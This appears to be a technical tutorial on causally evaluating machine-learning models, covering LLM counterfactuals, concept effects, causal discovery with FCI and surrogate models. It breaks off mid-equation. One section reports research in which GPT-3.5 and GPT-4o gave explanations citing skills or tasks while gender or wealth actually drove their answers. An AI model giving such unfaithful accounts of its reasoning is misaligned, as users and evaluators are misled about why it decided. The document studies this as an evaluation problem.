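A language model computes probabilities for the next word or piece of a word, draws one at random, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the model is nearly deterministic, but at higher settings the same prompt can produce different outputs, so an evaluator who changes the prompt has to choose whether to reuse the recorded draw or take a fresh one. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) argues that evaluators should generally take a fresh draw, by running the model again on the changed prompt and treating the result as one of the outputs that might have occurred.

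Suppose the bank uses a language model that approves a certain form with low debt 60% of the time and an otherwise identical form with high debt 30% of the time. If an applicant with low debt got the loan, then under Beckers's rule the probability that they would have been approved with high debt is 30%.

If the random draw is reused, the answer depends on how the software turns random numbers into words. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and approves a low-debt application if the number is below 0.6, or a high-debt one if it is below 0.3. The approved applicant's number was below 0.6, and half of those numbers are also below 0.3, so the chance of approval with high debt is 50%. Another program might use the same rule for low debt but approve the high-debt application when the number is above 0.7. No number below 0.6 is also above 0.7, so the chance is 0%. Both programs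 approve 60% of low-debt applications and 30% of high-debt ones, so ordinary testing cannot distinguish them.

Beckers regards these details as irrelevant to what people mean by a language model. If the software took its random numbers from the clock, the most likely answer to a different prompt could depend on whether we also supposed that it was Wednesday instead of Tuesday. Beckers therefore treats the draw as a basic chance event, with no hidden number behind it. Every word of the output depends on the whole prompt, so the output for the actual prompt gives no information about what the output would have been for another. Beckers proves that the counterfactual probabilities for a different prompt then equal the model's ordinary probabilities for that prompt. The proof relies on a definition of nondeterministic models that already limits what an observed outcome can show to the circumstances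 in which it occurred, so it won't persuade someone who rejects the definition. It also covers only changes to the prompt, not to the model's internal parts or weights.

The rival method, from Chatzi and colleagues and from Ravfogel and colleagues, replaces the model's sampling procedure with one that records the random numbers and favours counterfactual outputs close to the actual one. Both groups want counterfactual stability, which excludes any alternative output whose probability grew by a smaller factor than that of the actual output when the prompt changed. Suppose the bank's language model refused an applicant despite low debt. Raising the debt multiplies the probability of refusal by 1.75 (from 40% to 70%) and that of approval by 0.5 (from 60% to 30%), so stability excludes approval. On Beckers's rule, this applicant would have had a 30% chance of getting the loan with more debt.

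Many people would find stability more natural here, since it seems odd that extra debt could have turned a rejection into an approval. Beckers accepts that stability suits some purposes, and shows how to add it without modelling the random numbers. But it works against counterfactual explanations, which need outputs that differ from the actual one. An examiner can avoid the dispute by asking about approval rates. Under both approaches, the learner approves 30% of forms like this one when the debt is high, and anyone who can query the model often enough can check that figure. If a test must use a question about one past case, its instructions should specify whether the altered run gets a fresh draw.

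### Matching the question to a route

The evaluator's access to the learner limits which questions are worth asking. Stored predictions cover only the forms that people happened to submit. An evaluator who can query the learner can choose the forms, one who has the weights can change internal parts, and one who can retrain the learner can change its training data. The five routes below all produce models of the learner. A question about the applicant's life, such as the one about paying off debt, also needs a causal model of the world.

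| Question | Access needed | Route |
|---|---|---|
| How does the output change if someone alters an input or a concept? | Queries | Measure effects by changing the input |
| Which features seem to drive the output, when nobody can run the learner? | Stored predictions, with the features of each case | Infer causes from recorded predictions |
| What simpler rule gives the same outputs over many cases? | Stored predictions to fit the rule; queries to test it on altered cases | Fit a surrogate |
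| Do the network's internal parts work as a proposed causal model describes? | Weights | Match the causal model to the internal computation |
| How would the learner behave if its training data had been different? | Ability to retrain; weights and training data allow estimates | Model how training data shape the learner |

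## Measuring effects by changing the input

An evaluator who can run the learner can change one field of a loan form, resubmit it and compare the two outputs. But a restaurant review has no field for "bad service", so most of the work goes into producing the altered input. The full procedure is:

1. Choose a concept and two values to compare, such as good and bad service.
2. Choose the cases: the one input that a test question asks about, or a sample of inputs.
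3. List the other concepts that tend to vary with this one, and decide which of them must stay fixed.
4. Make a copy of each input in which the concept has its other value.
5. Check that the concept changed and that the fixed ones did not.
6. Run the learner on both versions, many times if its outputs are random, and record the difference.
7. For a claim about the learner in general, average the differences.

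### Average and individual effects

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, call the average difference the causal concept effect. For a classifier f, an image I and a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), it is

CaCE(C, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

The letter g stands for the process that turns concepts into images, such as photographing streets or pasting a cut-out car onto existing pictures. A classifier may respond differently to photographed cars and pasted ones, so an effect measured under one process may not hold under the other.

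A test question about one decision needs the effect for a single input. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define it for an input x whose concept changes to the value c′:

ICaCE(x, c′) = E_g[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

Here u is the situation that produced the input, such as one diner's evening at one restaurant. The formula averages because the same diner could have described a rude waiter in many ways. But the evaluator often has only one altered text, x′, and computes f(x′) − f(x).

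Comparing inputs that already differ is easier than changing an input, but it can give the wrong answer. Goyal and colleagues trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green, but the network learned to ignore colour. Switching a bar's colour left the answer unchanged, so the effect of colour was 0. TCAV, a method that scores concepts using the network's internal activations, still gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. When the researchers raised both figures to 99%, the network relied on colour, and switching it changed the output by 0.58 on average. TCAV again gave colour 1.0, the same score as for the network that ignored it.

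### What "all else equal" has to mean

Changing one concept while leaving everything else alone is straightforward only if the concepts don't influence one another. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient who writes to an online doctor about a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. In the paper's causal graph, one disease causes both the cough and the loss of taste, another causes the sore throat, and a bad cough can also cause a sore throat.

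To measure the cough's effect, an evaluator has to treat the other two symptoms differently from each other. The loss of taste is a confounder because it shares a cause with the cough and separately affects the classifier's output, so the altered message must still mention it. The sore throat is a mediator because part of the cough's effect passes through it. Whether the sore throat may change depends on the question the evaluator is asking.

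Suppose a classifier scores the urgency of such messages and gives this one 0.80. Deleting only the mention of the cough lowers the score to 0.60. Deleting the mention of the sore throat as well lowers it to 0.30.

- The direct effect of the cough holds the sore throat fixed: 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20.
- The total effect lets the sore throat change if the cough caused it. If there is a 50% chance that it did, the expected score without the cough is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.45, and the total effect is 0.45 − 0.80 = −0.35.

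Deleting the loss of taste as well would be a mistake in both calculations. Gat and colleagues also warn against holding fixed any variable that both the concept and the outcome influence.

Measuring the total effect requires a causal graph of the world, usually from an expert in the field, and the effect must be identifiable from that graph. Measuring the direct effect requires less, because the evaluator leaves the rest of the message unchanged. The direct effect is also the right choice for most questions about the learner, for the same reason that applicant 010's debt stayed fixed when only the income field changed. The evaluator should state whether a test question is about the total or the direct effect.

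### Ways of making the change

| Way | What the evaluator needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Cover part of an image | Queries | A covered region is equivalent to an absent concept |
| Render the input from scratch | Control over how inputs are made | Rendered inputs resemble the ones the learner will meet |
| Edit with a generative model | A generator trained on labelled examples | The generator changes only the requested concept |
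| Have people rewrite it | Paid writers and raters | Writers leave everything else as it was |
| Have a language model rewrite it | A capable model and a list of concepts to hold fixed | The model follows the list |
| Match it with a similar real case | A large labelled collection | A close match exists, and unlabelled differences do not matter |
| Remove the concept from the representation | The learner's training set-up | The altered network otherwise works like the original |

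The simplest of these changes is to cover part of an image. ReX, a tool by Hana Chockler and colleagues, does this systematically, using a definition of a cause that goes back to Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A region is a cause of the label if there is a set of other regions, possibly empty, such that covering all or part of the set leaves the label unchanged, but covering the region along with the whole set changes it.

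The definition identifies causes that changing one field at a time would miss. The learner approves applicant 101, who has a high income, low debt and an address in postcode A. It also approves 111, where only the debt is raised, and 100, where only the postcode is changed. "Covering" a field here means giving it the value that counts against the applicant. Covering the postcode leaves the applicant approved, but covering the debt as well gives 110, which the learner refuses. Low debt is therefore a cause of the approval, and by the same reasoning so is postcode A.

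ReX explains an image's label by searching for a minimal set of pixels that produces the same label when everything else is covered. Applicant 101 has two such minimal sets of features, income with debt and income with postcode, so an explanation that gives only one leaves out a cause. Covering also works only for concepts that occupy a region of the image, so an evaluator can cover a bicycle but not "night time".

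Rendering avoids that problem because the evaluator makes the image, as with the bars. Goyal and colleagues also pasted an object, at a fixed size and position, into pictures of bathrooms and showers. When 99% of the bathroom pictures and 1% of the shower pictures contained the object, adding or removing it changed the classifier's output by 0.694 on average. They chose two scenes that are easy to confuse because classifiers ignored the object when the scenes were more distinct. These effects are exact, but they apply only to images that someone can create to specification.

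For ordinary photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model that produces an image from a concept label, a class label and a random code. One version of their method generates two images from the same code with different concept labels and compares the classifier's outputs. The other infers a code for a real image, generates a copy with the concept switched, and compares the classifier's outputs for the copy and the original. Only the second version can measure the concept's effect for a particular image.

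| Dataset | True effect | Two generated images | Real image and generated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 99% and 1% red | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Bars, 99% and 50% red | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Bathrooms and showers, object in 99% and 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 |

In these tests, the version that handles single images missed about half or more of the effect. On coloured digits, both versions came within about 0.005 of the true value. On photographs of celebrities, where no true value was available, the single-image version estimated the effect of blonde hair on a gender classifier at 0.513, against 0.523 from another image generator, StarGAN. Agreement between two generators is weaker evidence than agreement with a true value, because both may make the same mistake. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator can itself learn confounded concepts, for example by adding cars when asked for bicycles.

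### From edited representations to rewritten texts

Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) judged that text generators were not yet good enough to rewrite a document with one concept changed, so in *CausaLM* they altered the document's representation, the numbers that a language network computes from the text and passes to a classifier. In their main example, a classifier labels political articles as positive or negative, and the evaluator wants to know how much its labels depend on adjectives. The politician an article discusses is a confounder, because writers choose different adjectives for different politicians.

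CausaLM continues the training of BERT, a language network, with two extra tasks. One is to tell whether a hidden word is an adjective, and training pushes the network to get worse at it. The other is to identify the politician's political orientation, which the network must keep doing well. Training minimises

L = L_language + L_control − λ × L_adjective

where L_language is the error on BERT's original tasks, L_control is the error on the politician task, L_adjective is the error on the adjective task, and λ sets the weight of the forgetting. The evaluator then runs each article through a classifier built on the original network and another built on the altered one. The estimated effect is the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over articles.

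Absolute differences don't show whether adjectives made the classifier more positive or more negative. Side effects of the extra training can also affect the estimate, because the method compares two networks on one text rather than one network on two texts, as the other methods do. The method only estimates what happens when a concept is absent, so it can't compare good service with bad.

CEBaB made it possible to compare CausaLM and other methods against texts written by people. Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. They paid crowdworkers 25 cents per edit to rewrite a review so that its description of the food, service, ambiance or noise became positive, became negative or was removed, while everything else stayed the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then labelled each text for all four aspects and gave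 it an overall rating of one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

The pairs show how much a learner responds to each aspect. Changing the food aspect from negative to positive raised the crowdworkers' ratings by 1.84 stars on average and a BERT classifier's predicted ratings by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42. An evaluator who treated the crowdworkers' ratings as the correct answer would therefore underestimate how much this classifier depends on service.

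Abraham and colleagues next tested how well existing explanation methods could estimate these effects without seeing the edited texts. Their baseline was a form of matching. To estimate the classifier's output if the service improved, it uses the output for a real review that has good service and the same labels for every other aspect. The table gives errors for the BERT classifier with five possible star ratings; lower is better.

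| Method | Overall error | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching baseline | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Difference between average outputs | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner (predicts the output from the concept labels) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP (Shapley scores for concepts) | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP (projects a concept out of the representation) | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
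| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues concluded that the naive baseline performed best. It was clearly best at estimating the size of an effect, but INLP matched it on direction, and S-Learner had the lowest overall error. S-Learner also had a lower overall error than the baseline on the three other networks they tested with five ratings. The comparison was also uneven, because the baseline and S-Learner used the direction of the change and predicted labels for the aspects, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM used neither. The more important result for an evaluator is that every method made large errors, and that TCAV and ConceptSHAP predicted the direction of an effect no better than guessing.

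By 2023, language models could do the rewriting. Gat and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review while holding the confounders fixed, and compared the estimated effects with those from CEBaB's human-written texts. They averaged the errors over five learners, 24 kinds of change and the three measures in the table above. ChatGPT's rewrites had an average error of 0.32, or 0.30 when the prompt included three worked examples. T5, a much smaller model trained on pairs of reviews and human rewrites, had the lowest error, at 0.28. The error was 0.58 for the matching baseline and 0.66 for picking any review with the right value of the changed aspect.

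Rewriting every text is slow and costly, so Gat and colleagues also trained a network to find better matches by placing each review close to correct rewrites of it and far from faulty ones. This method had an error of 0.52 and ran up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting. Adding the human-written counterfactuals to the pool reduced the error to 0.09. The network could evidently find good matches when they existed, so most of its error came from the lack of them in the original pool. In the hypothetical town, matching would fail completely for applicant 101, because nobody outside postcode A has a high income.

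Averaging over ten rewrites or ten matches per text reduced the error of every method, to 0.24 for T5 and 0.46 for the matching network. Rewriting also beat matching on a second benchmark, about opinions in tweets, but GPT-4 wrote the correct answers for that benchmark, which may favour rewriting by a similar model. Some methods ranked in the opposite order on a later benchmark, LIBERTy.

### Getting the order right

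Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for explanation methods, called order-faithfulness. A method meets it if it scores one change above another, on average, exactly when the first change has the larger causal concept effect. The scores don't have to equal the effects or be proportional to them. An explanation of the loan rule that scored high income at 0.10 and postcode A at 0.09 would pass on that comparison, even though the true effects are 0.75 and 0.25. Meeting this standard is enough to show an examiner which of two changes matters more on average, but not whether a change would reverse a particular decision.

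They prove that methods using approximate counterfactuals always meet the standard, but that every method using only observed data fails in some situation. For example, the hypothetical town's records cannot separate income from postcode, so a score computed from those records ranks the two the same way whether the learner uses only income or only the postcode. The ranking must therefore be wrong for at least one of those learners.

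The proof of the theorem's first half shows that the learner's expected output on an approximate counterfactual equals its expected output under the intervention. This equality may not hold for a real rewrite that also changes the tone of a review, so the edits still need to be checked.

### Testing a language model's account of its own answers

Language models often explain their answers in terms of concepts, so an evaluator can test an explanation by changing those concepts in the input. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials it picked the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it picked the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, and none of the explanations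 before or after the swap mentioned gender.

The method gives each concept in a question two scores. The causal effect is the average change in the model's distribution of answers when the concept changes, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The explanation-implied effect is how often the model's explanations present the concept as a reason for the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two sets of scores, which ranges from −1 to 1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts, rewrites the questions and judges which concepts an explanation cites.

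Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each version of a question. That is a small sample for estimating a distribution, so they used a statistical model that pools information across questions, which assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size. They tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams.

| Model | Stereotype questions (90% interval) | Medical questions (90% interval) |
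|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much for the scores to establish which model explains itself best. All three models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, likewise found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation, so an evaluator has to measure it again for each new combination.

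One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asks which is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o frequently chose the man who had asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Wealth therefore had a large effect on the answers (0.64), but no explanation mentioned it. Every explanation cited the men's tasks, which had almost no effect (0.03). Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the model decline to judge people when the question identified their social group.

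A fairly high score can hide an omission of the same kind. On this question GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, because its explanations always cited the tasks and the tasks had the largest effect (0.37). But wealth had an effect of 0.28 and appeared in only 2% of the explanations. With three concepts in the question, one correct match was enough for a strong correlation. To check whether an explanation conceals a cause, an evaluator should therefore look at the scores for each concept.

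### How the measurements go wrong

An edit can change more than intended, even when a person makes it. One CEBaB pair consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Most raters judged the ambiance negative in the first text and not mentioned in the second, so the pair counts as a change in ambiance alone. The overall rating rose four stars, from one to five, compared with an average rise of 0.91 for this kind of change.

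Gat and colleagues screened ChatGPT's rewrites by training small classifiers to label every aspect, then rejecting rewrites that changed an aspect meant to stay fixed. That check is worth copying, but it would not catch the Shorebreak pair, because the diner's general enthusiasm is not one of the four labelled aspects. Another check is to have two people make the same edit independently. CEBaB contains 176 pairs of edits made this way, and the overall ratings in most pairs differ by at most one star. That difference is small compared with the effect of food but about as large as the effect of service.

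Goyal and colleagues suggest two tests with known answers. In the first, the evaluator treats the class label as the concept, which should have a large effect on any accurate classifier. In the second, the evaluator adds a meaningless random label to each image, which should have no effect. On coloured digits, the class label had an effect of 0.152, out of a possible 0.2, and the random label had an effect of 0.003. Failing either test suggests that other estimates are badly wrong, though passing both doesn't prove that they are right.

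The altered input may also be unlike anything the learner met in training. No real X-ray has a grey square over a lung, and Feder and colleagues acknowledge that deleting every adjective can leave a sentence ungrammatical. The learner may then be responding to the grey square rather than to the missing lung. An evaluator can check for this by making the same change in several ways, such as covering the region with grey, a blur or tissue from another image. If the results differ widely, the method of covering accounts for part of the measured effect.

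Finally, changing one concept at a time misses causes that can stand in for each other. For applicant 101, changing either debt or postcode alone has zero effect, so an evaluator who stopped there would record that neither mattered. The same can happen when a review praises the waiter and mentions a generous tip, but an edit changes only one of the two. Matton and colleagues report that their method fails on some correlated concepts and propose changing several together. The number of combinations grows quickly, as 20 concepts allow 20 single changes, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. An evaluator who can't test them all should start with concepts that carry similar information, because those are the most likely to hide each other's effects.

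## Inferring causes from recorded predictions

An evaluator can't always test a model on altered inputs. A hospital might hold an archive of chest X-rays, the radiologists' findings for each one, and the outputs of a pneumonia classifier whose vendor does not allow outside tests. The evaluator then has to work out from these records which findings drive the output. Causal discovery is a family of statistical methods for inferring a causal graph from such records, and Sani and colleagues propose applying it to learners. One benefit, they say, is that an auditor needs only the predicted values, not the model itself.

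Records alone cannot determine what an intervention would do, so causal discovery also requires assumptions. An evaluator who uses the resulting graph as a reference model relies on those assumptions as well as on the data.

### From independence to arrows

Two features are independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. They are conditionally independent given a third feature if this holds among cases with the same value of that third feature. Suppose an enlarged heart often leads to fluid around the lungs, and the classifier's output depends on the fluid but not directly on the heart. Across the whole archive, enlarged hearts and pneumonia flags tend to occur together. But they are independent among X-rays with fluid, and also among X-rays without it, so an algorithm can infer that no direct arrow runs from the heart to the output.

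The pattern would be the same if the fluid led to the enlarged heart, so it doesn't determine the direction of that arrow. Other patterns do determine direction. Income and debt may be unrelated among a bank's applicants, but if the loan rule refuses someone outside postcode A who has a high income, that person must have high debt. Income and debt are therefore associated among refused applicants. When two unrelated features become associated once a third variable is held fixed, arrows run from both sides into the third.

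The PC algorithm, a standard method, starts with a link between every pair of variables. It deletes the link between two variables if they are independent given some set of the others, then directs as many of the remaining links as the pattern of independences allows. It assumes that the table includes every common cause of the variables in it, which is rarely plausible when people choose the features. In Sani and colleagues' account, a disease produces the findings on an X-ray, the findings produce the pixels, and the classifier computes its output from the pixels. A finding that the classifier does not use can still be associated with the output, because the same disease also produces findings that the classifier uses.

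Sani and colleagues therefore use FCI (fast causal inference), an algorithm that allows for common causes missing from the table. Methods that adjust only for recorded features can give badly wrong results when such causes are missing. In one of their worked examples, omitting one feature can reduce a second feature's causally adjusted Shapley score to exactly 0, even though the second feature affects the output.

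### The procedure and its four kinds of result

1. Label each input with features that people can name, such as "effusion" (fluid around the lung).
2. Record the learner's output for each input.
3. Run FCI on the table of features and outputs, with the constraint that an output cannot cause a feature of the input.
4. Read off the link, if any, between each feature and the output.
5. Repeat the search on bootstrap replicates, which are new tables made by drawing rows at random from the original with replacement, and count how often each feature comes out as a cause or possible cause.

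| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feature → output | The feature is a cause of the output |
| Feature ↔ output | The feature is not a cause; something missing from the table affects both |
| Feature ∘→ output | The feature is a cause, or something missing from the table affects both, or both are true |
| No link | Feature and output are independent once some set of the other recorded features is held fixed |

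A plain arrow can stand for an indirect effect, such as when a finding leads to an unlisted finding that the classifier responds to. The graph also has no equations, so an examiner could use it to grade answers to "Does fluid around the lung make any difference to this classifier?" but not to "Would it still have flagged this X-ray without the fluid?" Questions about features with a ∘→ link have no settled answer, so the examiner should leave them out of the test.

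### A simulation with known causes

Sani and colleagues first tried the method on artificial black-and-white images containing horizontal bars (H), vertical bars (V), circles (C) and rectangles (R). Each variable is 1 if the shape is present, and Y is the label a network learns to predict. Bernoulli(p) means "1 with probability p", and expit(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability.

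- U₁ and U₂ ~ Uniform(0, 1)
- H ~ Bernoulli(U₁)
- V ~ Bernoulli(1 − U₁)
- C ~ Bernoulli(U₂)
- R ~ Bernoulli(expit(0.75H + 0.5C))
- Y ~ Bernoulli(expit(−0.5 + 2.5V + 1.75C))

Only vertical bars and circles affect the label. The label equals 1 in 38% of images with neither, 78% with a circle alone, 88% with a vertical bar alone, and 98% with both. Circles also make rectangles more likely, so rectangles are associated with the label without affecting it.

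The team generated 5,000 images and trained a network that reached 81% accuracy on 2,000 test images. A classifier that recognised both shapes perfectly and always chose the likelier label would also be right 81% of the time, so the network was about as accurate as possible. They then left circles off the feature list, as a human expert might do by mistake, and ran FCI on the other three shapes and the network's outputs. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause and gave rectangles a ↔ link.

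The independence patterns show how this is possible. Horizontal bars make rectangles more likely, so if rectangles affected the output, horizontal bars would be associated with the output too, even among only the images with a vertical bar or only the images without one. They aren't, so the association between rectangles and the output must come from something not on the list.

The equations in this test determine what causes the label, but the trained network may respond to something else. Sani and colleagues could only "reasonably hope" that the network responded to the same features that caused the label. In a 2023 revision, they built a classifier whose last stage was a simple formula and confirmed from its coefficients that only vertical and horizontal bars affected the output. When they left horizontal bars off the list, FCI again gave the right answer, this time about triangles. The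 method has passed tests with known answers, but those tests used only a few clean shapes and thousands of images.

### Birds and chest X-rays

The two studies on real images used existing collections that people had already annotated.

| | Birds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Images analysed | 3,538 | 239 |
| Task | Choose among 9 groups of species | Pneumonia or not |
| Accuracy of the network | 86.57% | 74.55% |
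| Features | 26 | 7 |
| Bootstrap replicates | 50 | 100 |
| Most stable causes or possible causes | Wing shape, wing pattern, tail shape | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration (unusually dense lung tissue), effusion |

Sani and colleagues found these results useful and, for the X-rays, reassuring, since doctors associate all three findings with pneumonia. But they call this their "subjective assessment" and say they have no expertise in birds or lungs. Nobody knew what caused either network's predictions, so they had no correct answer to compare their results with. A plausible list of causes is weak evidence in any case, because a network can reach the right diagnosis for the wrong reasons.

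They also compared the results with those of SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single input. Both methods highlighted areas of the bird or the lung but did not show which of their properties mattered. FCI can distinguish wing shape from wing pattern, although the two features occupy the same part of the image, because people had labelled them separately.

The bird results changed with the settings. In the 2023 revision, the network's accuracy is the same, but the most stable causes are size, eye colour and bill shape. None of the original three is among them, although other passages still name wing shape and wing pattern. The only visible change in the procedure is a stricter threshold for the independence tests, 0.00001 instead of 0.05. A user whose answers matched one version's list of causes would fail a test based on the other's.

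The X-ray results stayed the same, but the team's choice of images tied the findings to the diagnosis more closely than in an ordinary hospital archive. The team took 120 images with pneumonia and chose its comparison images from those whose reports listed no findings, so every image with one of the seven findings was a pneumonia case. The graphs FCI produces can have extra link types for samples selected in this way, but Sani and colleagues set them aside as irrelevant to their purposes.

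The stability count includes ∘→ links, so a feature could score 100% without FCI ever ruling out a hidden common cause. Bootstrapping shows how much the result varies with the sample, but every replicate is missing the same features and uses images chosen in the same way.

### When postcode and income always match

In the hypothetical town, where postcode A and high incomes always occur together, postcode is perfectly associated with approval, although its average effect on approval is only +0.25.

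"Income decides" and "postcode decides" fit the town's records equally well. An evaluator could refute both by resubmitting the two kinds of approved form with only the postcode changed, if that were possible. The learner would still approve one form (100) despite its new postcode, and would refuse the other (110) even though its income was the same as before.

FCI cannot replace those two queries. Among applicants with the same income, neither the postcode nor the output varies, so the two count as independent given income. By the same reasoning, income and output count as independent given the postcode, and income and postcode count as independent given the output. Software that deletes links only after finishing a round of tests will remove all three links, leaving the output with no causes, while software that deletes links as it goes will keep whichever it tests last.

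The inferred causes also exclude debt, because half of the approved applicants and half of the refused ones have high debt. This is correct for this town, where changing a resident's debt never changes the result, but it becomes wrong once someone with a high income applies from outside postcode A.

### Assumptions and how they fail

Sani and colleagues assume that no feature on the list is an exact function of another, which does not hold in the town. They suggest that a person may have to remove some features first. If the evaluator removes the postcode, FCI will give income a ∘→ link to the output. That link allows for a hidden common cause, but nothing in the graph identifies the postcode.

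The method also assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects a missing causal link and not a coincidence. Suppose a fraud detector flags an order whenever the billing and delivery countries differ. Half of the billing addresses are domestic, as are half of the delivery addresses, and the two are independent. Knowing only one of the countries doesn't help to predict a flag, since half the orders are flagged either way. FCI would delete the link between each country and the output in its first round of tests, although the two countries together determine every output.

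Finally, the tests require enough data. They treat a failure to detect an association as independence, so they can miss true causes in a small sample. The problem grows with each feature held fixed. Holding six yes-or-no findings fixed divides the 239 X-rays among 64 possible combinations, an average of fewer than four images each. For the bird data, Sani and colleagues merged 312 yes-or-no attributes into 26 features and never held more than four fixed at once.

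Near-matches between features cause the same trouble as exact ones. If 1% of the town's high-income residents lived outside postcode A, 1,000 records would include about five of them. Two or three would have high debt, and any conclusion about the postcode would depend on those few people. Even with plenty of data, FCI may return only ∘→ links if the patterns cannot rule out hidden causes. Sani and colleagues consider this a legitimate negative result because it shows that the chosen features and background knowledge are not enough to identify the causes.

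### Explanatory causal effects

The task is easier when the records list every input that the learner receives, because nothing else can affect a deterministic learner's output. In *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, Li, Tran and colleagues (2022) assume that the records leave out no common causes. Since the output doesn't cause any of the inputs, its direct causes are the inputs that remain linked to it after the independence tests. The evaluator doesn't need the rest of the causal graph, which would take far longer to find.

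Suppose X is a yes-or-no input and a direct cause, and p′ is the combination of values that the other direct causes take in a particular case. The explanatory causal effect of X in that case is

ECE = P(y | X = 1, p′) − P(y | X = 0, p′)

where y stands for a positive output, such as an approval. For an input that is not a direct cause, the effect is 0. Both probabilities come straight from the records. If a bank's records covered all eight kinds of applicant equally, the effect of postcode A would be 1 − 0 = 1 for applicant 111 and 1 − 1 = 0 for applicant 101. Averaged over the four combinations of income and debt, it would be the correct +0.25. In the hypothetical town the calculation for 111 fails, as matching does, for want of high-income applicants outside postcode A.

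Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not handle hidden variables. If circles were missing from the list of shapes, the method would count rectangles as a cause, because rectangles would still be linked to the output and the method has no ↔ link to use instead.

Li and colleagues' evidence is mostly agreement with other explanation methods. They explained random forests, which combine many decision trees, trained on public data about incomes, German credit applicants and mushrooms. On the income data, three of the five top-ranked features matched those from logistic regression coefficients, and four matched those from a method that shuffles one feature at a time. On the credit data, three of five matched in both comparisons, and on the mushroom data, three of four did. They argue that the remaining differences are reasonable. But logistic regression coefficients can reflect mere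 association, so two methods may agree because they make the same mistake. The team also had the random forests, so it could have changed the inputs and measured the effects directly.

### CHIME

All of this requires labelled features, which many image collections lack. Sani and colleagues looked into extracting features automatically but found no suitable technique, partly because the extracted features often matched nothing a person would recognise. *CHIME* (Biswas, Corti and colleagues, 2022) gets the labels from crowdworkers instead. The method first produces saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that contribute most to an output. Workers name what they see in the highlighted areas, and the researchers combine the names into a list of concepts. Causal discovery then produces a graph of the concepts and the output, which the researchers use to estimate each concept's effect and answer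 "what if" questions.

Biswas and colleagues tested CHIME on two image classifiers and report evidence that its explanations reflect the concepts behind the predictions. In a master's thesis on the method, Biswas tests whether CHIME uncovers biases that the researchers planted. This is better evidence than a plausible list of concepts, because the researchers know at least part of the correct answer in advance.

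The workers also introduce errors. Biswas notes that a highlighted patch might matter for its colour, its shape or the object it shows, and that crowd labelling is open to subjective perception and biased sampling. A concept that no worker names never enters the graph, so the brightness of the whole photograph could easily be left out. CHIME also needs more than stored outputs, since making a saliency map normally requires running the learner. An evaluator who can run the learner can use the graph to choose which concepts to change first, and then check the graph's arrows by experiment.

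## Fitting a simpler model to stand in for the learner

A graph from causal discovery can show that income affects a bank's decisions, but it has no equation for working out whether a particular applicant would get the loan. An evaluator can supply one by fitting a surrogate, a model that imitates the learner and is usually simpler. The procedure is:

1. Choose a form, such as a weighted sum, a short decision tree or a small network.
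2. Choose the inputs, which may be recorded cases, altered copies of them or random combinations of features.
3. Collect the learner's output for each input.
4. Fit the surrogate to those outputs, not to what happened afterwards, such as whether borrowers repaid.
5. Compare the surrogate with the learner on inputs that played no part in the fitting.

The last step usually measures output fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the learner's. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 references for this comparison. An overall rate of agreement can make a surrogate look better than it is. If a bank's model approves 3 applicants in 100, a surrogate that refuses everybody agrees with it 97% of the time. The review also describes calculating fidelity separately for each class, which would show that this surrogate gets every approval wrong.

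### A perfect copy with a wrong account of debt

Fitting a weighted sum to all eight cases of the loan rule by least squares gives

score = 0.75I − 0.25D + 0.25P

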